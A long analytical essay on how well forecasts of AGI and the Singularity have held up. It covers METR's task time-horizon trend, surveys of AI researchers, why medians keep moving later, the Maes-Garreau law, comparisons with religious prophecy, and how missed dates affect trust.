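Future progress in knowledge is hard to predict because some of it depends on new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished insight from "grind", progress that comes from a lot of ordinary work. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Insight is harder to estimate, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem from the nineteenth century. They could say only that its age suggested a solution was probably not imminent. A proof came fourteen years later, in November 2026, with the help of AI.

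The three-factor argument defeats a confident prediction of 2010, but it is a weaker objection to a wide distribution of possible dates. Suppose a forecaster is so unsure about R that the plausible values cover ten orders of magnitude. That is about 33 doublings of computing power, or 33 to 50 years at the rate Bostrom assumed. The result is still a forecast, though a vague one, and Yudkowsky did not object to forecasts of this kind. He advised people who lacked a sharp model to put numbers on their uncertainty and to remember that the numbers described their own ignorance. But he thought people could almost never time such an event correctly until about two years beforehand, "and often not even then".

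A forecaster in 2026 can also study machines that do enough general work for people to measure how their abilities are growing. Moravec had no such machines in 1988. If people can measure those abilities directly, they no longer need separate estimates of hardware, knowledge and the relation between them, because a machine's performance already reflects all three.

### Waiting for a signal

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argued against waiting until AI is visibly close before naming a date. He argued that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to scientists who work on them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he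 produced one.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky inferred that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected no such alarm for AGI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people who do not act without an alarm will at best act too late to help much.

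A reader on the forum MetaFilter objected that AI has had "the exact opposite problem" and has been ten years away for longer than the reader has been alive. The reader and Yudkowsky are both right about their own examples. Simon and Moravec expected advanced AI too early, while Wright and Fermi underestimated how close they were to success. Yudkowsky's cases show that insiders can badly misjudge how far off a technology is, even just before it arrives. That counts against anyone who is confident that AI is far off or that it is near. The cases do not show how often a technology that seems decades away is really five years away, because he chose technologies that had arrived.

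### Measuring the length of tasks

Forecasters who disagree with Yudkowsky argue that trends and models can narrow the range of likely dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives them some support. It examines five well-known cases and concludes that predictions from models are better than those from judgement alone. Volunteers who checked the forecasts in one of Kurzweil's books found them surprisingly good, although his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

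The trend that forecasters now use most comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called the 50% time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has AI agents attempt each task several times. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon uses human time to measure how hard a task is, so the agent itself may finish in a few minutes.

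The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the rate has changed. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

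| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

These changes greatly affect any date derived from the trend. In March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour, a seven-month doubling time implied that AI would manage a task that takes a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in the middle of 2029. The same calculation from November 2026, with a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives September 2027, almost two years earlier.

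Errors in the horizon itself matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests the effect of errors in METR's estimates of human working time. A plausible systematic error would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon grows by that factor in a little over four months, so the error would move the date by only about four months. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis, although the author could not rule out bias from METR giving its harder tasks to its better workers.

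Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a task's difficulty for AI barely increases as the time it takes a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but increases steadily above that. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth was easier than it looked. This does not explain the recent acceleration, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes when it began.

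### Forecasts that came due

Predictions based on this trend have missed in both directions. Extrapolating the seven-month doubling time from March 2025 would have given a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026. METR found 27 hours, which the old trend would not have reached until the end of 2027. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but that difference alone cannot explain a miss of about a year.

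Greenblatt erred in the other direction. He had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, reached about two hours and 17 minutes. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, since growing tenfold a year is the same rate as doubling every 3.6 months, but the prediction also covers 2027.

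Cotra, whose median of around 2050 Yudkowsky had attacked, now works at METR. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this much too low, because a new model had reached about 12 hours after only a few weeks. She now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure of 27 hours is very close to her January forecast. The new tasks may be harder than the old ones of the same length, in which case her March guess was better than it looks. She had good reason to be unsure in March. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model properly.

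Most of these misses were by a factor of four or less in the horizon, or about a year in time. The trend is therefore a fairly good guide to software abilities a year or so ahead. That is better than one would expect from Yudkowsky's remark about two years, but it falls far short of dating the Singularity.

Longer-range forecasts have done worse, and in recent years many of them were too late. AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people can. The combined median was 2061 in 2016, when 352 researchers answered, and 2060 in 2022. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, 2,778 researchers took part and the median fell thirteen years, to 2047.

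Nobody can yet score those medians, but the 2016 survey also asked about smaller achievements. The researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and language models were doing so by 2023. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems routinely and without help only around 2060. That date now looks decades too late, since it falls 34 years after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although people had some part in that proof and proving one theorem is not the same as doing routine research.

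Survey answers can also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of the researchers when all human occupations would be fully automatable, and their combined median was 2116. That was 69 years later than the median for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two dates should be close together, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Either many respondents had no settled view for the survey to measure, or they read something into "occupations" that the question did not mention. A reader who sees only one of the medians cannot tell how much the wording affected it.

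Forecasts from before 2010 were usually too early, as Simon's, Moravec's and Yudkowsky's were. People who corrected for this by adding decades tended to be too late. If AGI arrived in 2030, Moravec's date would have been 20 years early and the 2016 survey's 31 years late. Lias warned in 2000 that just adding a few decades would not correct the enthusiasts' dates, and the evidence supports him on this point.

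### From a trend to a transformation

METR's time horizon is a good subject for forecasting because it has a definition, METR measures it often, and forecasters soon find out how accurate they were. A transformed society has none of these advantages. To predict one from the time horizon, a forecaster has to assume that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work and to other fields, and that people will use the machines widely once they exist.

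METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do everyone's job. The human completion times used for comparison came from people who, like new employees, had no background in each task, and someone who knew the project would have been faster. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or computer security. They also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people still share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

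Companies have begun to publish figures on their own work that suggest how large the difference may be. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these figures with the time horizons expected from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

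If progress on real work followed the same trend with a lag, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only about a year and a half, the time needed for five doublings. Naam's more important claim is that the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If so, the delay grows every month, and shifting METR's curve later by a fixed amount can't date a change in real work. But four months is a short period to measure, and Naam's expected horizons are estimates, since METR had not tested those models directly. He also acknowledges the objection that some of the tasks inside the companies may have been impossible for anyone. His comparison gives a reason to doubt dates that assume benchmark progress and real progress are the same, but it does not establish a later date.

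METR's November tests support a similar conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. AI research includes choosing what to study next, so this weakness could delay full automation even while the time horizon on programming tasks keeps doubling. METR did find that models were improving at such work, but it has no curve for judgement as long or as regular as the one for software.

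The trend's speed also depends partly on the arrival of advanced AI, which is the event forecasters use the trend to predict. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Work that would have taken two years at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times the speed and 8 months at 3 times. If AI is causing most of the acceleration, the speed will probably change again as the AI improves, and a straight line on METR's graph will be wrong.

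An early date for automated AI research also does not settle when superintelligence will come. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion would require progress to keep accelerating even with a fixed number of computers. The pace of progress has already roughly doubled without a shortage of computers for experiments. Davidson took this to rule out the strongest claims about such a shortage, but thought one could still occur later.

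### Always seven years away

Even a forecaster who knows the probabilities exactly will often seem to be wrong. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in each year, if it has not happened already. The chance that it has not happened after n years is 0.9ⁿ. This is 53.1% after six years and 47.8% after seven, so the median falls in year 7.

A newspaper might report that the forecaster "predicts year 7", but the chance that the event comes in exactly that year is only 0.9⁶ × 0.1, or 5.3%. The most likely year is year 1, at 10%, because the event can happen in a later year only if it has not happened already.

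If an event has the same chance of happening each year until it occurs, and the median forecast is year 7, then nearly half the time year 7 will end without the event. If the forecaster has learned nothing that changes the yearly chance, the new median is year 14. The forecast has moved by seven years even though it was correct, and it may move again.

| Years passed without the event | Chance of waiting this long | Median at that point |
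|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Year 7 |
| 7 | 47.8% | Year 14 |
| 14 | 22.9% | Year 21 |
| 21 | 10.9% | Year 28 |

The same thing happens with a radioactive atom. However long it has lasted, it is as likely as not to decay within one more half-life, so the estimated date of decay moves later without any error by the physicist. A forecast that is always seven years away is therefore not enough to show that the forecaster is incompetent or dishonest. But the public learns little from a point date, because the same "year 7" could come from this forecast or from one that puts nearly all the probability between year 6 and year 8. Missing the date would be ordinary bad luck for the first forecast and a serious failure for the second.

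The cluster that Armstrong and Sotala found can be tested in the same way. A forecaster who gave AI a 3.5% chance each year would always say it was twenty years away. If that chance had been right from 1950 onwards, the probability of still having no AI in 2012 would have been about 11%. Sixty years of such forecasts are therefore suspicious, but the forecasters could still have been right about the odds.

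The example does not justify keeping the same yearly chance regardless of what happens. Another forecaster might have said 2% a year instead of 10%. The probability of 21 years passing without the event is 65% under the 2% forecast and 10.9% under the 10% forecast, so 21 such years favour the lower figure by about six to one. Anyone who started out undecided between the two should by then have moved most of the way to 2%.

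A constant yearly chance of arrival doesn't fit most AI forecasts very well, because it implies that nothing is bringing the event closer. People who expect AI soon usually point to better hardware, better methods and more money, which should raise the chance each year and shorten the expected wait. If they still say "seven years" after seven years of the progress they expected, they underestimated how much progress AI would need.

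Moving the median later does not excuse a forecast that was too narrow. Yudkowsky's 2001 curve put very little probability on the years after 2020, so when 2020 ended without a Singularity, he could not have said that his median had merely moved later.

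## Whether dates reflect wishes, interests or apocalyptic belief

Many of the people who named early dates for the Singularity also hoped to live forever or needed donations for their work. Some critics therefore suspect that forecasters place the event just inside their own lifetimes, while others see the dates as religious prophecy in technical language or as a way to raise money. Researchers can use evidence to test these suspicions, at least roughly. But a forecaster with such a motive could still name the right date.

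### Just in time to live for ever

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, gave the best-known version of the suspicion that dates reflect wishes in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium in 2007. He took it from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers. They thought the first superhuman AI would quickly develop the means to do this, so they only had to stay alive until the Singularity. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the year each such person expected uploading with the year that person would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose account Kelly quotes, the two years matched for every person.

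Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. The match may also have had nothing to do with death. If a group of colleagues in their mid-forties all expected uploading in about 25 years, each would have named a year close to their seventieth birthday.

Kelly and a helper gathered a new set of predictions and compared them with the forecasters' dates of birth. Half of the predictions placed the Singularity within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lived to 100. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed a similar hope about other technologies, so Kelly named his conclusion the Maes-Garreau Law. According to the law, most favourable predictions about technology will fall on or before the "Maes-Garreau Point", the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it. Kelly admitted that he had not researched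 many other predictions to confirm the law.

Kelly's law is much weaker than what Maes reported. She found that predicted dates fell near the end of the predictor's life, whereas under Kelly's law most dates need only fall before the predictor's death. His chart did not quite support even this weaker claim, because only half the dates met that condition, even on his assumption that everyone would live to 100.

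The list, which put Bostrom under 2004 and Yudkowsky under 2005, had worse problems. Someone who knew several of the people on it complained that every entry they could judge was misleading.

| Person | Year on Kelly's list | Person's age in that year | What the person had said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2004 | 31 | A broad distribution over the twenty-first century and beyond |
| Yudkowsky | 2005 | 26 | A range that began in 2005, which he later disowned |
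| Minsky | 2070 | 143 | On another occasion, most likely "5 to 500" years |
| Kurzweil | 2045 | 97 | The Singularity in 2045, but uploading and longer lives in the decade before |

None of these entries is close to a seventieth birthday. The errors for Bostrom and Yudkowsky help Kelly's weaker claim by adding two people who supposedly expected the Singularity within their lifetimes, but they don't support the idea of a last-minute rescue. Neither man would have been threatened by old age for decades. The years listed for them had already passed when Kelly published his chart.

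The critic also objected to how people got onto the list. Someone who expects the Singularity in two hundred years has little reason to talk about it now, so a search for public predictions will mostly find people who expect it sooner. Turing and Good were missing, perhaps because they had not used the word "Singularity". A better study would choose people by something other than their public predictions, such as attendance at a particular AI conference, and ask each of them how likely the Singularity was in each period.

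Kelly's second explanation does not involve a fear of death. He thought change had become so fast that people could no longer imagine the world after their own lifetimes, so they dated whatever they could imagine to before their deaths. If he was right, dates could fall within forecasters' lifetimes even if none of them wanted to live for ever, so readers could not tell from the list whether a date reflected a wish or a failure of imagination.

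### Age and expected dates

Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim on their own collection of predictions. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of those 55, or 22%, placed AI within five years of the forecaster's estimated death, before or after.

If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before the forecaster's expected death to thirty years after it, about 17%, or nine, would have fallen in that ten-year window. Twelve did, so the predictions clustered there only slightly, if at all. The test also favored the theory by counting AI predicted to arrive up to five years after the forecaster's death as a match, although that would be too late to save the forecaster.

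The mistake about who was an expert does not affect this result, since the test pooled all the forecasters. But Armstrong and Sotala reduced each forecast to a single year, which was one of the faults in Kelly's list. Their test also does not refute Kelly's weaker law, because AI that arrives twenty years before a forecaster's death still arrives within the forecaster's lifetime. But fitting that law is weak evidence about motives. A healthy thirty-year-old can expect to live another fifty years, so any forecast they make of AI within that time will fit the law, whatever their reason for making it.

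AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used a later version of the same data for a different check. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were eighty, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a sixty-year-old a wait of twenty, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age explained only about 0.03% of the variation in how long people expected to wait.

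AI Impacts added that human-level AI may be the wrong event to test. It would not save anyone from dying, whereas uploading would and the Singularity might. The law could hold for those events even though it fails for human-level AI, but nobody seems to have tested this on a good sample. Although Yudkowsky told people under forty that they would never die of old age, the dates he gave in 2001 do not fit the law, because his range ended when he would be about forty-one.

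A wish to survive is an even worse explanation of the near dates that people give now. Kokotajlo and Soares, for instance, both fear a disaster, and hoping to live longer doesn't usually lead people to predict an earlier death for themselves. They may have other motives, but hope can't explain why optimists and pessimists name the same years.

AI Impacts suggested a broader test of wishful thinking, which would compare how good people expect AI to be with how soon they expect it. If people who expect great benefits also expect early dates, wishes may be affecting their forecasts. But the same pattern could also appear if people who think AI is near chose to work on it and then became hopeful about their work. A reader of *Futurism's Track Record* told transhumanists to stop setting arbitrary dates within current life expectancies, but neither test found that they do this to suit their own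 ages.

### Prophecy in technical language

Nick Szabo was one of the seven people who in 1995 estimated dates for indefinite lifespans. He later called the Singularity incoherent and basically religious, and saw the capital letter as a sign of this. But his main arguments were about technology. He expected exponential growth to flatten as it approached physical limits, and he thought specialised machines would easily outcompete any general intelligence in the market.

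Whether these claims are true doesn't depend on what the Singularity resembles. The claim about specialised machines has held up badly, since general-purpose language models now write essays, software and mathematical proofs. The claim about growth is surely true in the long run, but one of Szabo's readers replied that computing power could double many more times before reaching its physical limits. Machines may therefore surpass human ability before growth levels off.

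James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, found that Jewish, Christian and Buddhist prophecies all describe a future society without war or want, in which people live far longer. In one Buddhist text, people will live for 80,000 years. Enlightenment writers kept these hopes but expected science and reason to fulfil them, and Hughes saw the Singularity as a continuation of that tradition. He also thought that most Singularitarians, like religious believers, saw history as moving towards its end regardless of what people do.

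This last point fits some Singularitarians better than others. Kurzweil argued that his trends had continued through wars and depressions, so his date hardly depended on anyone's choices. Yudkowsky made his dates depend on war, money and whether his own institute existed. Hughes made a different religious comparison for Yudkowsky, calling the Singularity Institute a "messianic" project because a small group was trying to build a mind that would save everyone. But a small group can also try to develop a vaccine, so the label describes the size of the ambition and is not evidence about whether the machine would work.

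The anthropologist Beth Singler studied such groups directly. At a transhumanist conference in Britain, she heard speakers call for technology to end suffering and look forward to a future beyond the human body. Their search for an ultimate ground of morality sounded to her rather like talk about God, but they strongly denied this when she raised it. She also studied "Roko's Basilisk", a notorious 2010 thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. Some members recognised in it Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for not believing is so great, and others said they had heard the same thing in Sunday school.

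Singler's evidence is good on how these people talked and what frightened them, but little of it concerns dates. The basilisk has no date. One dated prediction did come up at the conference, which coincided with the match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A speaker was pleased to have won a bet with another academic about when a machine would do this. So the same meeting could include both echoes of religion and an ordinary forecast that came true.

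A Facebook group called "Singularity 2045" went much further towards ritual. It asked members to message friends or strangers about the Singularity on the first day of every month, at 20:45 (to match the year) or earlier. The group called 2045 its "deadline" and believed that greater awareness would bring the event sooner. Kurzweil had forecast 2045 and given reasons, but the group turned the date into a target without explaining how messages about "nanobots" would help meet it. Other people who took the Singularity seriously found this embarrassing.

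### Camping's date and Kurzweil's

The American preacher Harold Camping announced that the Rapture, when true Christians would rise to heaven, would come on 21 May 2011, and that the world would end in October. Neither happened. On 21 May, Hans Elde, a transhumanist about to start university, compared Camping with his own movement in Singularity Weblog's *Irrational Certainty* (2011). He quoted a talk from a few years earlier in which Kurzweil said that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and surroundings and project images directly onto people's retinas. Elde objected that Kurzweil made such predictions without disclaimers. Like Lias, he thought each failed prediction made outsiders less willing to believe in the Singularity.

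Elde was right to object to the certainty, which is a fault in any forecast. But he had chosen predictions that failed, and the volunteers who checked a whole book of Kurzweil's forecasts found them surprisingly good. Camping calculated his date from the Bible, so no measurement made before 21 May could have shown he was wrong, whereas Kurzweil based his on trends in computing, which anyone can check years before 2045. Kurzweil may well be mistaken about how hardware leads to a Singularity, but a critic has to show where his reasoning fails.

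A predicted date's resemblance to religious hopes is a reason to examine it more carefully. People who hear that they will soon be able to avoid death have a strong motive to believe it on weak evidence, and this was as true in 2001 as in 1844. The resemblance can also explain why some people join a group, or why a year on a graph becomes a slogan.

A prediction's resemblance to apocalyptic belief cannot show that the year is wrong. If someone were about to invent a machine that could cure ageing or kill everyone, an accurate description of it would sound like a prophecy. Nuclear weapons gave new life to religious and secular fears of the end of the world in the 1950s, and the weapons were real. Since true and false warnings would both sound apocalyptic, the tone doesn't help much to tell them apart. A LessWrong reader joked that if the Singularity was a religion, it was the only one with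 a plausible mechanism of action. The two sides disagree about whether the mechanism is plausible, which is a question about machines.

### What believers do when the date passes

People who make the comparison with doomsday groups often also expect believers to hold on even more firmly after their date fails. This idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them first.

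Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity then began to seek it and to look for converts. The book attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up jobs and friends for the prophecy could not easily admit that it was false, so they tried to reassure themselves by persuading others.

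In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly compared this account with newly public papers from Festinger's archive. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the date. *When Prophecy Fails* says that no publication printed a letter that one of Martin's followers sent out in August, but he found it in the September issue of a magazine. The researchers' own notes describe members pressing teenagers to accept that they were among the 144,000 people the aliens would save. By Thomas Kelly's account, Martin took back her prophecy after it failed, and the group soon broke up.

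He also found that the book treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book describes this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the first saucers had failed to arrive, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half. The book presents that visit as an example of how much energy the group now put into winning converts.

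The observers may also have changed the outcome. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he made a sarcastic remark about one of Martin's messages and left the house. A leading follower went after him and said that he himself had too much at stake to doubt. When Riecken came back and said that his doubts had gone, Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Thomas Kelly concluded that Riecken had caused much of what the book described, and that its authors knew their central claims were false.

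Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, dispute the charge of deliberate deception. They point to notes in which Riecken repeatedly told people that he received no messages, and suggest that his remark, made at about four in the morning, was a slip caused by tiredness. They also could not find support in the archive for one of Thomas Kelly's claims about that night. But they accept that *When Prophecy Fails* may contain serious distortions and say that Kelly's broader argument may prove correct. Even if nobody lied, the most famous case is too unreliable to use for predicting how believers react to a failed date.

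Later studies mostly contradict this. Kelly lists research on a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions did not lead to more recruiting, and in some cases led to less. *When Rituals Fail* gives the example of the Millerites, American Christians who expected the world to end on a calculated date in the 1840s. Many left after what became known as the "Great Disappointment", but others stayed, and the Seventh-day Adventist church grew out of the movement.

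Some scholars of religion maintain that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Thomas Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than ones that dissolved. He found that of five groups that one influential review cited as survivors, two had fallen apart at once, one had lost many members and one had left no clear record. So there is no good rule for predicting whether people who set dates will believe more strongly or give up when the dates pass.

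Yudkowsky rejected his early futurism in 2003, when most of the dates in his predicted range were still in the future, but he continued to believe that superhuman AI was coming. Keeping that belief could reflect stubbornness or good sense, since the event could still happen even if the predicted date was wrong.

AI forecasters could use an excuse like the one in Martin's last message, which explained that the flood had not come because her group had done so much good. *AI 2027* says that its dates hold only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, so if 2027 passes quietly, the forecasters could also claim that their warning had worked. Unlike Martin, they stated the condition beforehand, and other people can check it. The excuse may be fair if companies have paused or governments have restricted training, but it will be no better than Martin's if development has gone ahead at full speed.

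### Money, attention and caution

Szabo also thought the Singularity was a good way to sell AI research to investors who liked high risks and high rewards. Entrepreneurs spent tens of thousands of dollars to attend Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found, and critics of the basilisk accused its supporters of using fear to raise money for AI research. But none of this shows that money changed anyone's date. Better evidence would come from people who changed their dates when their interests changed, or from people with opposite interests who named the same dates.

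In 1999 Yudkowsky forecast the Singularity for 2020. In January 2001, six months after helping to found an institute that needed donors, he changed the date to 2008. The 2020 forecast had assumed that he would not be in charge, and by 2001 he was, so the change does not necessarily reflect the institute's need for money. He may have overestimated his own importance, which is also a kind of bias, but one that would have affected him even without donations.

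AI researchers have an interest in making their field seem important, yet in 2016 their combined median forecast for machines that could do every task was 2061. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* finds that predictions looked fairly similar over the decades, apart from a few rather optimistic early ones. If funding alone determined the dates, they would probably have moved much closer in booms and further away when funding collapsed. This comparison is rough and does not rule out smaller effects on particular people.

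Some people suspect a career motive behind the cluster of predicted dates 16 to 25 years away. That explanation would be more convincing if people with careers in AI favoured these dates more than others did, but whether they did is unknown because of the faulty column in Armstrong and Sotala's data.

For companies, the most useful evidence is whether outside checks support their claims. METR's estimate roughly confirmed Anthropic's claims about its own pace, although the company had a strong commercial interest in making them. Anthropic's forecasts of powerful AI in every field aren't necessarily as reliable, since they go far beyond what METR examined. But the case shows that rejecting a forecast because of who made it can be as serious a mistake as believing it.

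People with opposite aims also use near dates. A company can use one to attract investors, while Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, uses a similar one to argue that companies should slow down. His group moved its dates later during 2025, when *AI 2027* was famous and a firm 2027 would have been easier to publicize, so a wish for attention may not explain both.

Poor forecasters may still be rewarded with attention. *futurist predictions*, a review on the programmer Dan Luu's website, checked the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to judge. All of them had poor records. A futurist can evidently become well known without being accurate, but this does not show that naming early dates made these futurists famous.

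Sceptics can gain from predicting late dates, mainly by looking sober and avoiding refutation. Yudkowsky complained that Cotra's late median had guided a funder's spending, which suggests that the estimate was convenient. But Cotra later published an account of how she had underestimated AI, which people protecting a convenient belief do not usually do.

The clearest evidence that interests affect dates comes from forecasters who have admitted it, some for later dates and some for earlier ones. Alexander chose later dates than Kokotajlo's partly because a less dramatic forecast is safer. An *AI 2027* co-author accepted its early date partly because people needed to hear how soon things might become extreme. Neither described a financial motive, and the shifts they described amount to a few years.

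## What a public date does to trust and to action

Lias feared that a missed date would make outsiders distrust a whole group, but he gave only two brief examples. Yudkowsky's missed dates now provide a fuller case, and research on other kinds of warning gives some idea of how people react in general.

### What readers did with Yudkowsky's old dates

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, "Death with Dignity", in which he treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel thought that many readers, especially newcomers, were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky, so he checked how Yudkowsky's early forecasts had turned out. He found that two had clearly failed, one of a nanotechnology disaster and one of superhuman AI by 2020. He concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to any other intelligent person who has thought about it for a long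 time.

This is a milder reaction than Lias feared. Garfinkel gave less weight to Yudkowsky's probabilities but did not reject the warning, and even thought that AI might deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival. He wrote because he thought people still trusted Yudkowsky too much two years after the 2005 to 2020 range had run out, which also counts against Lias. But Lias was worried about outsiders who hear about the failures and cannot judge the arguments. Garfinkel knew enough to judge them himself, and he believed that most newcomers hadn't heard about the failures.

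One commenter defended Yudkowsky by replying that the Institute had called its range "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. He thought the wording sounded more like a 70% range than a 90% one. Yudkowsky's figure was 90%, but the Institute's sentence didn't include it, so the commenter had to guess Yudkowsky's confidence and underestimated it.

The same commenter compared the criticism to digging up someone's school essays, since Yudkowsky was barely twenty at the time and had disowned his early views. Garfinkel later answered that few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. He thought the old prediction mattered because it was so similar to the current one. He also defended using old predictions because their outcomes are clearer, while nobody can yet tell how well newer arguments will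 hold up. A missed date can therefore remain important for decades, because it may be the only part of a forecaster's views that anyone can check against what happened.

Another critic called a mixed record "the price of entry" for original work. Most people with clean records have them because they never made large claims, so readers who count only failures will end up trusting people who say very little. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. He was right, but his evidence could not show how reliable Yudkowsky was, because he had deliberately picked failures. He said so in the post and later conceded that he had not done enough to support its main claim. A fairer test would include Yudkowsky's successes and compare him with others who gave dates at the time.

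Yudkowsky saw an advantage in having been plainly wrong. In the 2021 essay that contains his imaginary conversation with Moravec, he wrote that his contempt for "pretended dignity" had allowed him to notice his mistake. Someone who used the same bad reasoning but spread their probability over a very wide range of dates might never have had to admit an error.

Old dates also survive in catalogues. The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* credits Patrick Grady with the collection on the site Boys Who Cried AI and quotes its stated purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication". The entry on Yudkowsky cites Garfinkel's post, an argument about whether to trust him, as its source for a sentence from 2001. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people, including six by Elon Musk and three by Yudkowsky. These lists show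 that people keep and use old dates, but not that reading the lists makes anyone take AI less seriously.

Naming a precise year may reduce a forecaster's credibility even before that year arrives. In the forum discussion *Who are the people that most publicly predicted we'd have AGI by now*, one commenter guessed that people might dismiss Kurzweil, whose date of 2029 has not yet passed, because they see his naming of specific years as "crankish overconfidence".

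### False alarms about tornadoes

Tornado warnings provide far more data on the effects of false alarms, since about three-quarters of the warnings issued in the United States are false. Forecasters have long feared a "cry-wolf effect", in which people who hear too many false alarms ignore a real warning.

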